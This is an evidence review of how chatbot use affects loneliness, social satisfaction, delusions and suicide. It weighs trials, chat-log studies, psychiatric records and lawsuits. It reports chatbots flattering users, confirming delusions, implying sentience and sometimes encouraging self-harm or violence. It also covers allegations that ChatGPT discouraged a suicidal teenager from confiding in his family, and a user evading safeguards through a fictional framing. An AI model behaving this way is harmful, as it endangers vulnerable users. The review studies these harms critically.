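Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT as their main assistant, have used it for at least a month, browse mainly in Chrome and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The last condition probably excluded some of the people who benefit most from AI. A blind man who relies on an assistant to read his post might want far more than $40, and two weeks without it could have left him more isolated. The results therefore apply best to regular users who could manage without AI.

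Participants also knew what they were giving up, as they must in any trial of this kind. Someone who has agreed to two weeks without AI and is asked each day how many people she has talked to may guess what the researchers expect and call a friend. Zhao and colleagues had the control group give up AI for a day partly to reduce this problem, but they can't have removed it, since people surely expect more from two weeks than from a day. Mood didn't change, which is somewhat reassuring, because participants who wanted to report a benefit would probably have said they felt happier as well.

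Uneven dropout may also have biased the results. In the two-week group, 86% of people completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group, perhaps because the bonus was $80 for complying for two weeks and $5.71 for complying for a day. If the people who left the control group were becoming less lonely anyway, their absence would make giving up AI look better than it was.

Bias from dropout is unlikely to explain the entire result. If the control group had kept as many people as the two-week group, the extra people would have made up about 13.5% of those remaining. By a rough calculation, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 0.7 SD more than everyone else's to cancel the whole effect, which is a lot for two weeks. But the confidence interval almost reaches zero, so a much smaller imbalance could make the result indistinguishable from chance. Zhao and colleagues got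 similar estimates when they weighted the analysis to correct for dropout.

About 19% of the people who finished the two weeks used AI at some point when they weren't supposed to, so complete abstinence might have made a slightly larger difference.

### Trials that give people a chatbot

Most other trials give people a chatbot instead of taking one away. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, it found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

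This doesn't contradict the deactivation experiment. A simple comparison between two groups of about 90 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or more, which is four times the effect that Zhao and colleagues found. Repeated surveys make a trial somewhat more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect an effect of 0.1 SD.

Guingrich and Graziano found that Replika users who most wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and that those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships. The researchers think this may be cause for concern. But their measure of impact ignored direction, so a person who said Replika had greatly helped her friendships scored the same as one who said it had greatly harmed them.

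Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested whether texting a stranger eases loneliness more than messaging a chatbot, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Every day for two weeks, each of 300 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, messaged a chatbot that the researchers had told to be friendly and supportive, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student and by about 2% in each of the other groups. Students in both messaging groups sent eight to ten messages a day, so the number of messages alone does not explain the difference between them.

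Whether the chatbot was bad for these students depends on what they would have done otherwise. It made no difference to someone who would have written in a journal, but it was a poor substitute for texting a classmate. The classmate was a better correspondent and could also become a friend to have lunch with.

Li told 404 Media that people feel better immediately after talking to a chatbot, but that it isn't clear whether the feeling lasts. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found the same in a much larger British trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They asked 2,028 adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At one extreme it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal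 interest in the user, and at the other it was cold and formal.

People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. These versions also lifted people's mood slightly more after each conversation, though that benefit shrank too. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who talked to these versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and became more interested in having an AI companion in future.

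None of this changed how people were doing at the end of the month. Between users of the warmer and colder versions, emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being combined) differed by 0.00 SD, and social health (loneliness and social connection combined) by 0.04 SD. The trial was large enough to make a difference of more than about 0.1 SD unlikely on either measure. This is good evidence that a month of short conversations with a warmer chatbot does the average adult no more harm than with a colder one. It is weaker evidence that either is harmless, because the comparison would not show a harm common to both.

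Kirk and colleagues also reported that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they call a sign of dependency. This figure may overstate dependency because they sorted everyone into four groups by whether liking and wanting had gone up or down, so ordinary fluctuations would produce this pattern in some people even if nobody were becoming dependent. The comparison between versions of the chatbot is more informative. Among every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version, about one more showed the pattern than among 23 who talked to a relationship-avoiding one.

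The subject of conversation made a small difference to emotional health. After a month, people assigned to discuss personal and emotional matters were 0.06 SD worse off than people assigned to discuss British politics. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 adults in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once. Those who discussed their feelings were no worse off than these adults, while those who discussed politics were slightly better off. The difference between the groups therefore seems to reflect a benefit from the political conversations more than harm from the personal ones, though this comparison is less reliable because the researchers had not assigned people to the two studies at random.

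### Chatbots that always agree

A chatbot may also affect how people feel about their friends without reducing how often they see them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had American adults discuss personal dilemmas with a chatbot in twelve sessions over three weeks. Some used a version that affirmed whatever they thought, while others used a neutral version or one that challenged them. The study had 1,364 participants, including a group that had no chatbot.

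By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one. The average ratings were 5.51 and 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD. The sycophantic group spent as much time with others as before. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and the narrowing of the gap between those two feelings statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction.

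A shorter experiment by the same researchers suggests how this might happen. After one conversation about a problem, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot thought it would take more effort to be understood by a friend, relative or partner. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked the problem through. A man who has spent half an hour hearing from a chatbot that his brother was unreasonable may see little point in calling his sister, who would ask what he said to provoke him.

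The effects were not concentrated among people with few friends or an agreeable personality. This is some evidence that vulnerable users are not the only ones who need to worry, but detecting differences between such groups usually takes a larger trial than detecting an average effect.

Real assistants probably differ less from one another than the versions in this experiment did. Ibrahim and colleagues told the sycophantic version to agree with users, and used a second model to remove any remaining affirmation from the neutral one. They also chose topics where agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The result on social satisfaction was exploratory, not one of the main outcomes they set out to test. Because it compares one kind of chatbot with another, it supports making assistants less flattering more than giving them up. Like Kirk and colleagues, they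 found no difference in general emotional well-being.

Many users would choose the sycophantic version anyway. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions, 54.6% most wanted to keep using it, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. Few of them were probably considering how three weeks of use would affect the way they saw their friends.

### Why heavy users often do worse

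The figures that cause the most alarm come from comparing heavy chatbot users with lighter users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

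The version of the chatbot people were assigned made no detectable difference to their loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence or problematic use. People chose how long to talk to it, and their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. Those who talked for longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and socialized less.

An early version of the paper also reported that people who used voice were slightly less lonely than people who typed. But that analysis adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, and voice had led people to use it for longer, about 6 minutes a day compared with 4. Voice and text users who spent the same amount of time on it are different sorts of people, so comparing them loses the benefit of random assignment. The revised paper's finding of no effect is more credible.

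The result for heavy users has the same problem. Fang and colleagues assigned each person a chatbot, but people chose how long to talk to it beyond the daily task. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which rules out the simplest explanation, that heavy users were lonelier all along. But something that happened during the month could have made some people both lonelier and more inclined to use the chatbot.

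Suppose 100 of 1,000 users go through a break-up during a study and become 1 SD lonelier. Half of them start chatting heavily, compared with a tenth of the other 900. That makes 140 heavy users, of whom 50 (36%) have been through a break-up, and 860 light users, of whom 50 (6%) have. The heavy users end up 0.3 SD lonelier on average than the light users, even though the chatbot has affected nobody. Illness, a new job in a strange town or a bad winter could produce the same pattern.

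Following people for longer helps show which change comes first. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries every three months for a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots went on to feel more isolated, and people who became more isolated went on to increase their social use. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size.

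On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but heavier chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected later. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonely, since only the first link appeared on both measures. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Folk also avoids the word "spiral", because something else in people's lives could be driving both changes.

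Other surveys have the same limitation. Ibrahim and colleagues note that recent surveys link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but that the direction of the link is unclear. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, a summary of research on people who use chatbots for companionship, reports a similar correlation between frequent chatting and low well-being.

The amount of use doesn't always predict how people are doing. In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users about their life satisfaction, relationships, how capable they felt and how well they knew themselves, then surveyed 624 of them again in September. *Wellbeing and AI use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that well-being tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that minutes and days of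 use were barely related to well-being, and that just under 70% of users said life was going well or very well, about the same as the general public.

Using AI deliberately and feeling in control of it did correlate with well-being. 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, gives a correlation of 0.36 between deliberate use and self-knowledge, the strongest of the four correlations. This may also have a common cause, since people who are good at controlling their habits probably use AI more deliberately and have better-ordered lives. Telling someone to use Claude more deliberately might therefore not improve her well-being.

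Relationships did not change significantly over the six months, and the only measure that fell significantly was how capable people felt. This is only partly reassuring, because everyone in the study was already using Claude in March. If AI had left them with less company in their first year of use, their starting scores would already have included that loss. The study also had no comparison group without AI, and fewer than three in ten people answered the second survey. Anyone who had stopped using Claude because it was bad for them had little reason to reply.

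These studies disagree about heavy use partly because they measured different things. Folk and Dunn asked about social use, whereas a Claude user may spend most of their time on code and spreadsheets. Time spent confiding in a chatbot may reveal much more about a person's need for company than time spent debugging. Fang and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well, because longer use was associated with loneliness whatever topics they had assigned. But their participants only had to talk for five minutes, and someone who keeps chatting about the history of technology long after that may also be looking for company.

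### Adding a chatbot and taking one away

Trials that add a chatbot measure something different from trials that remove one. Someone asked to talk to Replika for ten minutes a day probably takes the time from television or her phone, and she can still ask her father how long to roast a chicken. She can also keep using any AI she used before. About half of Fang and colleagues' participants already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, so the trial added only a little to what they were already doing.

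When researchers take AI away from an ordinary user, she loses every use of it at once, including for tasks she would otherwise have asked someone to help with. If the main social harm of an assistant is that people stop asking each other for help, ten extra minutes of chat would hardly show it, but two weeks without AI might. So a trial that adds a chatbot can correctly find no effect even if a trial that removes one correctly finds that using AI does harm.

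Giving up AI for two weeks is not the exact reverse of starting to use it. The benefit may be temporary, since a woman who loses ChatGPT may ring her father in the first week but go back to a search engine by the third month. The two weeks may also understate what she has lost over the years, because a lapsed friendship will not necessarily revive that quickly. And she is probably the only person in her office who has given up AI, so her colleagues have no new reason to come to her with questions.

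The randomised trials are easier to reconcile when each is matched to the question it can answer.

| Trial | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Do regular users become less lonely if they give up AI for two weeks? | Yes, slightly |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Is a daily chat with Replika worse for social health than word games? | No large difference |
| Li and colleagues, reported by 404 Media | Does a chatbot relieve new students' loneliness as well as a stranger does? | No, only about as well as a journal |
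| Kirk and colleagues | Is a warm chatbot worse for well-being than a cold one? | No, but people become more attached to it |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Does a flattering chatbot make other people seem less satisfying than a neutral one does? | Yes, slightly |
| Fang and colleagues | Does it matter whether people talk or type, or what they discuss? | Not detectably |

Together, these answers make it unlikely that chatbots have a large effect on the average adult within a month. They don't rule out a social harm of around 0.1 SD, which most of the trials were too small to detect or weren't designed to look for. Only the deactivation experiment measured such a harm directly, and it needs repeating, preferably with a longer break and with people who would want more than $40 a week to give up AI.

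The two trials that found social harm found different kinds. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people enjoyed other people's company less but spent as much time in it, whereas the clearest change in Zhao and colleagues' deactivation experiment was that people saw more of each other. The difference makes sense given what each trial changed. Ibrahim and colleagues varied how a chatbot responded to personal problems, which could alter what people expect of their friends. Zhao and colleagues mostly took away a tool for errands, which gave people more reasons to talk to someone. If both effects are real, a less flattering assistant would help with the first problem but do little about the second, because someone who gets an honest answer about roasting a chicken still has less reason to call her father.

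## Whether chatbots cause mental health crises or attract people already in them

Trials of ordinary users are far too small to show whether chatbots cause rare crises. About 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year, according to a meta-analysis by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues, *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (2019). At that rate, Kirk and colleagues, who followed 2,028 adults for four weeks, would have had to run their trial about 24 times to expect one new case. Most evidence about delusions and suicide therefore comes from people who have already come to harm, which makes it hard to tell what the chatbot contributed.

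### Four explanations

Suppose a 28-year-old man who has never seen a psychiatrist arrives at a hospital convinced that he and his chatbot have discovered a new source of energy. His phone contains thousands of messages about it. The chatbot may have caused an illness he would not otherwise have had. It may instead have made an illness he would have developed anyway start sooner or become more severe. Or he may have turned to the chatbot because he was already ill, awake at night and had few people who would listen.

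Another possibility is that the chatbot played no part. About half of American adults use one, and delusions often borrow from the technology of the day. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a classic 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, in some cases through invisible wires attached to the bed.

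| Explanation | What happens first | If the person stops using the chatbot | Cases in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot causes the illness | Heavy use, then the first symptoms | They stay well, if they stop early enough | More people become ill |
| It worsens the illness | Some symptoms or a known illness, then heavy use, then a sharp decline | The illness is milder or shorter | About as many people become ill, but more relapse or need hospital care |
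| People becoming ill seek it out | Symptoms, then heavy use | No change | No change |
| It merely appears in the record | No particular order | No change | No change, but more records mention chatbots as more people use them |

People may seek out a chatbot because they are ill and then get worse because of it. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis who thought online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. After six weeks of medication he had improved only a little, and he had gone from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot harmed him only if it caused or worsened his illness. His psychosis began before this heavy use, so the chatbot probably didn't cause it. It may have slowed his recovery, or his growing use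 may have been a sign that the treatment wasn't working.

Many chatbot users would also have mental health crises even if chatbots had no effect on them. At the usual rate, about 320,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would develop psychosis each year. Roughly 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide, which would mean about 110,000 deaths a year among the same users. These figures are crude because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age and income, but they show that a few hundred known cases are not enough to establish that chatbots make such events more common.

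### Reports from users and relatives

The largest collection of individual accounts comes from The Human Line, a support group for people who believe AI has harmed them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports submitted through the group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each report and noted symptoms, what the chatbot did and what happened afterwards.

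Of the 185 reports, 102 (55%) clearly described delusions. In almost half of those, the chatbot had reportedly confirmed the belief. The most common subject of the delusions was the chatbot itself, and 47 people believed that AI was conscious. Across all the reports, 57% described social isolation, 17% described the loss of a job, and four reports described a death by suicide.

The Human Line has said that more than 60% of its members had no history of mental illness. In the 185 reports, 55% of people who wrote about themselves reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. The figure for all the reports is 32%, but this is almost certainly too low, because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. Only 8% of those who wrote about themselves reported a psychotic disorder, though that is still many times the rate in the general population. These figures suggest that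 people with earlier problems are over-represented, as three of the four explanations would predict, but that most affected users had never had a diagnosis of psychosis.

The timing is only weak evidence that chatbot use came before the symptoms. The median length of use was 12 months and the median duration of symptoms was four months, but different people answered the two questions. Also, someone who used ChatGPT for recipes for eight months may have begun using it heavily only after becoming ill.

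The reported harms also cluster in the middle of 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. If cases rise when a chatbot becomes more agreeable, that is evidence that the chatbot causes or worsens them. However, The Human Line opened its form in August 2025, and people tend to report recent events, which could also explain the cluster. Only 86 reports gave a date.

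Morrin and colleagues say their findings are not evidence of prevalence or causality. Nobody verified the diagnoses, and only people who already blamed a chatbot had reason to fill in the form. The raters also disagreed fairly often about whether a report described delusions, probably partly because some accounts were only a few lines long.

### Nearly 400,000 messages from 19 users

Conversation logs don't depend on people's memories. Moore and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, collected 391,562 messages supplied by 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or by their families. Several of the 19 had come through The Human Line, and journalists had already reported on some. The researchers described 28 kinds of message and used a Gemini model to find them. On a sample of 560, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

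Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%, and implied that they were sentient in 21%. About four-fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o.

Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed that users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 of them. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%. They discouraged violence in response to only 17% of the 82 messages in which users had violent thoughts about others. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, 17% and 33%.

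These logs are strong evidence that chatbots played a part in users' delusions. One participant began by having a chatbot write fiction and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters, a delusion that formed during the conversations rather than before them.

We still can't tell from the logs how these people would have fared without a chatbot, and Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. They also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so every log contains delusions because of how they selected the logs. When a user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Affectionate messages may have kept people talking, but people already deeply involved would also have written more messages and more affectionate ones.

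Researchers can learn more by changing the chatbot's side of the conversation. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests newer models on transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and compares the models' replies with those the users originally received. It found that current chatbots still behave in ways typical of these spirals, so the problem is not confined to GPT-4o. However, the test does not measure how a person would react to the replies.

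### News stories

Most people have learned about these cases from the news, which gives a distorted picture. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) analysed 71 articles about 36 cases, published between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 61 articles that made clear how severe the outcome was, 57% reported a suicide, compared with 2% of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied.

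Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often a crisis ends in death. Forms filled in by the people affected leave out those who died, while newspapers rarely report on someone who spends a month believing he has invented a new physics and then recovers. The 57% is also a share of articles, not people, and some cases appear in several articles. Chung and colleagues may also have raised that figure by using "ChatGPT suicide" and "character AI suicide" as two of their five extra searches.

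The articles contained little evidence that could distinguish between the four explanations. Just over half relied on chat logs or screenshots, and only one in 61 drew on police or medical records. Yet about three-quarters attributed the outcome to the AI system's behaviour. In *AI chatbots and mental health*, an Open Forum article for the general public, the researchers said that the press often does this "despite limited supporting evidence". A reporter with a transcript can quote what the chatbot wrote but may know nothing about the person's family history, medication or sleep.

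### Clinical cases and hospital records

Doctors' reports of psychosis in chatbot users tend to describe several causes at once. Joseph Pierre and colleagues at UCSF treated a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She was also taking a stimulant and had gone without sleep. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a patient's doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the main cause. Such reports cannot show whether the patients would have become ill without the chatbot.

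According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched the records of almost 54,000 patients treated by a Danish psychiatric service between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found mentions of a chatbot in the notes on 126 patients. In 38 cases, they judged that chatbot use was compatible with harm, including 11 cases of delusions, six of suicidality or self-harm and five of eating disorders. Notes on 32 patients described uses that might have helped their mental health, such as company or learning about their condition.

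Thirty-eight patients in 54,000 is 0.07%, but this is not the rate of harm, because clinicians had no instructions to ask about chatbots and probably missed many cases. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, adds that some patients admit to using a chatbot but don't reveal what they told it. Mentions in the Danish notes grew more frequent over time, which all four explanations would predict, because the public was also using chatbots more. The researchers point out that they don't know what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot.

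*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar review of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. It notes that, apart from the Danish study, the existing evidence consisted mainly of case reports, opinion pieces and simulations. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users. Evidence of these kinds can't show how often the problem occurs.

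On this evidence, chatbots most likely worsened the condition of at least some people who were already vulnerable. In the logs, chatbots repeatedly encouraged delusions, which a psychiatrist would expect to be harmful, and many of the people affected had earlier problems. There is less evidence that a chatbot can make someone ill who would otherwise have stayed well. That claim is also harder to test, because a hidden vulnerability could always explain the illness.

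### Would a rise in cases be visible?

Sceptics can argue that more than a billion people use chatbots, so if chatbots caused psychosis in healthy people, cases would have risen visibly by now. This is a good argument against a large effect on ordinary users. At the usual rate, about 73,000 of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would develop a psychotic disorder each year. If chatbots doubled the risk for the half of adults who use them, there would be about 36,000 extra cases a year, and psychiatric staff would have noticed the increase.

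The argument is much weaker if the danger is confined to people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day. If 1% of adults do so and it triples their risk, there would be about 1,500 extra cases a year. That would be a serious harm to those 1,500 people, but a rise of only 2% would be barely noticeable in national figures.

Even a country with excellent records would struggle to detect a 2% rise. Denmark has about 6 million people, so at the same rate it would have some 1,600 new cases a year. A 2% rise would add 32 cases, but chance alone would typically move the total up or down by about 40. Changes in drug use, migration or diagnosis could easily hide a rise or produce a false one. Many people also have symptoms for months before they see a psychiatrist, so a rise that began in 2025 might not appear in the statistics until much later.

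Research on cannabis and schizophrenia shows how long it can take to establish cause. Carsten Hjorthøj and colleagues (2021) used Danish registers to estimate the share of schizophrenia cases that heavy cannabis use might account for. The share grew from about 2% in 1995 to between 6 and 8% since 2010. The estimate required decades of data on the whole population, and researchers still argue about how much of the link is causal.

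If chatbots worsen existing illness, we would expect more relapses, longer hospital stays and perhaps more deaths, but not more new cases, so the argument doesn't count against that view. An effect on suicides would also be hard to detect. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, and 300 additional deaths would be a rise of 0.6%, less than the total often changes from one year to the next.

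### The lawsuits

Courts are now considering this question in individual cases. The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that it gave him information about methods, offered to help with a suicide note and discouraged him from telling his family. They also allege that OpenAI had removed safeguards that would have ended such conversations.

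OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that Adam had thought about suicide for several years before he used ChatGPT, that he found information elsewhere, including on another AI platform, and that he got around the safeguards by saying he was creating a fictional character. It also says ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted.

Two of these replies are about how Adam would have fared without ChatGPT. If he was suicidal before he used it, it may not have caused his condition, but it could still have worsened it. If he could find the same information elsewhere, the case resembles the example of the second assassin, in which the victim would have died anyway. That reply doesn't address the allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from talking to his parents, since a website with the same information would not have done that.

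In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI. Four concern the suicides of people aged 17, 23, 26 and 48. Users brought the other three, alleging that ChatGPT drew them into delusions or otherwise harmed their mental health. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

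Allan Brooks, a Canadian and one of the survivors, is perhaps the most useful case for the view that a chatbot can be the main cause. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (New York Times, 2025) that he had no history of mental illness, and that three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT convinced him he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He gave up the belief after he asked Gemini about it and was told it was almost certainly false. One contrary opinion doesn't end a typical delusion, so Brooks may never have been psychotic in the strict sense. But he was badly misled, and it is hard to see how he would have come to believe this without a chatbot.

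Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American, died by suicide in October 2025 after long conversations with Gemini. His father sued Google in March 2026. The lawsuit alleges that Gemini convinced Gavalas he was on a secret mission to free his sentient AI wife, and that this belief led him to attempt an attack near Miami's airport. Google has replied that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times.

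Plaintiffs give different accounts of causation. A California man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he already had, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. By contrast, EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a 13-year-old who was active and well adjusted until she began using Gemini on a school laptop. The lawyers say that she never sought it out and that it appeared in Google's search engine one day. This is so far only an allegation, but if true, it is evidence against the idea that only troubled people end up in these conversations.

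The number of lawsuits is growing quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the private suits in California's state courts now form a single coordinated proceeding, and that lawyers filed four more in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. Eight state attorneys general announced suits the same day, after Florida did so in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They may be able to prove this without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death. No court appears to have decided yet whether a general assistant caused a user's delusions or suicide.

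When courts do decide these cases, they will answer a narrower question than researchers do. In California, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only cause. A jury could therefore find OpenAI liable for worsening an illness it did not cause. Such verdicts would not show whether chatbots raise or lower the total number of suicides, because people whom a chatbot helped, for example by persuading them to call a friend, have no reason to sue.

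### Trials of therapy chatbots

There is better evidence that a chatbot can improve mental health, at least under supervision. Researchers at Dartmouth College built a chatbot called Therabot by training a language model on therapy conversations written for the purpose. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues randomly assigned 210 American adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to use it for four weeks or join a waiting list. Among Therabot users with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average, about 0.85 standard deviations more than on the waiting list. Among those with anxiety, symptoms fell by 31%.

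This effect is far larger than the 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations or so found in trials of everyday use, partly because these participants had much more room to improve. The waiting list may also have exaggerated the benefit. People on it knew they weren't getting treatment yet, and some may have put off other steps, such as seeing a therapist, because they expected help later. A comparison with another kind of support would probably have shown a smaller difference.

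The result weakens the claim that chatbots are harmless because they only produce text. If a few hours of conversation can lift someone's depression, other conversations can presumably worsen it. The result is also a reason not to keep distressed people away from chatbots altogether, especially those who would otherwise get no help.

The trial is not evidence, though, that ChatGPT or Gemini is safe for people in crisis. The researchers screened out people with psychosis, mania or active suicidal thoughts, who are most at risk. They also monitored the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed to be in danger or Therabot gave an inappropriate answer. Nobody does this for people who talk to a general assistant. Participants used Therabot for an average of just over six hours during the whole trial, while some of the people in the lawsuits used a chatbot for that long in a day.

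The trial was also too small to detect rare harms. About 106 people used Therabot, and even if none had been seriously harmed, the true risk could have been as high as 3%. Telling a general assistant to act as a therapist doesn't make it equivalent to Therabot. Moore and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which chatbots in therapy settings stigmatised people with mental illness and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking.

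### Studies that could separate the explanations

Researchers could find out whether symptoms or heavy use come first by following people who are at high risk but not yet ill. About a fifth of people whom specialist clinics identify as at high risk of psychosis develop it within two years. A study of 1,000 such people would include about 200 new cases, compared with probably none or one among 1,000 ordinary adults. If participants shared their chat logs and answered short weekly questions about their symptoms, researchers could see whether chatbot use or symptoms changed first. Something else, such as losing a job, might still have caused both.

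Only an experiment can deal with that problem. Giving people with psychosis a more sycophantic chatbot would be unethical, but researchers could test a protective measure. The doctors who described the case of substance-induced psychosis suggest care plans that restrict access to chatbots during an acute illness. A hospital could randomly assign consenting patients to such a plan or to ordinary care. If patients with the plan recovered faster or relapsed less often, that would be good evidence that chatbots worsen psychosis. If they did no better, people becoming ill probably seek chatbots out without being much affected by them.

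Developers routinely test new versions on randomly chosen users, so they could run a much larger experiment by giving some users a less agreeable chatbot and leaving others with the current one. If 0.07% of users normally show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, as OpenAI estimated, a developer would need about 500,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in that rate. A university couldn't run a study that large, but each group would be less than a thousandth of ChatGPT's users. The developer shouldn't measure the outcome from conversations alone, though, because people might confide less in a chatbot that agrees with them less.

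To find out whether chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, the company would have to link its experiment to health records, with users' consent, and count first diagnoses among people with no psychiatric history. New cases are so rare that detecting a fall of one-fifth would require following about 1.3 million people in each group for a year. A developer working with a country that has national health records could do this, but probably nobody else could.

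## When people act on a chatbot's advice

Far more people ask chatbots for ordinary advice than talk to them in a crisis. They ask what to do about a rash, how to register to vote, or whether they were wrong to leave a friend off a guest list. An answer normally does harm only if four things happen: it is wrong or one-sided, the user believes it, the user acts on it, and the result is worse than if they had relied on whatever they would otherwise have used. The first three happened to the man with the sore calf, so whether the chatbot harmed him depends on the fourth.

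A chatbot's error rate is not enough to estimate the harm it does, because an unsafe answer does harm only if the user believes it, acts on it, and would otherwise have done something better. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 answers in 1,000 are unsafe, that users believe 40 of these and act on 30, and that in half of those 30 cases they would otherwise have done something just as bad. Then 15 answers in 1,000 do harm. If 100 of the other answers lead people to do something better than they would have done without the chatbot, it helps more people than it harms, though the total harm could still exceed the total benefit.

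Advice can sometimes do harm without meeting all four conditions. A false diagnosis can keep someone awake for a week even if they do nothing about it, and a person can misread an accurate answer. But most studies of advice measure one or two of the conditions, and it helps to know which ones a study measured.

### Medical questions

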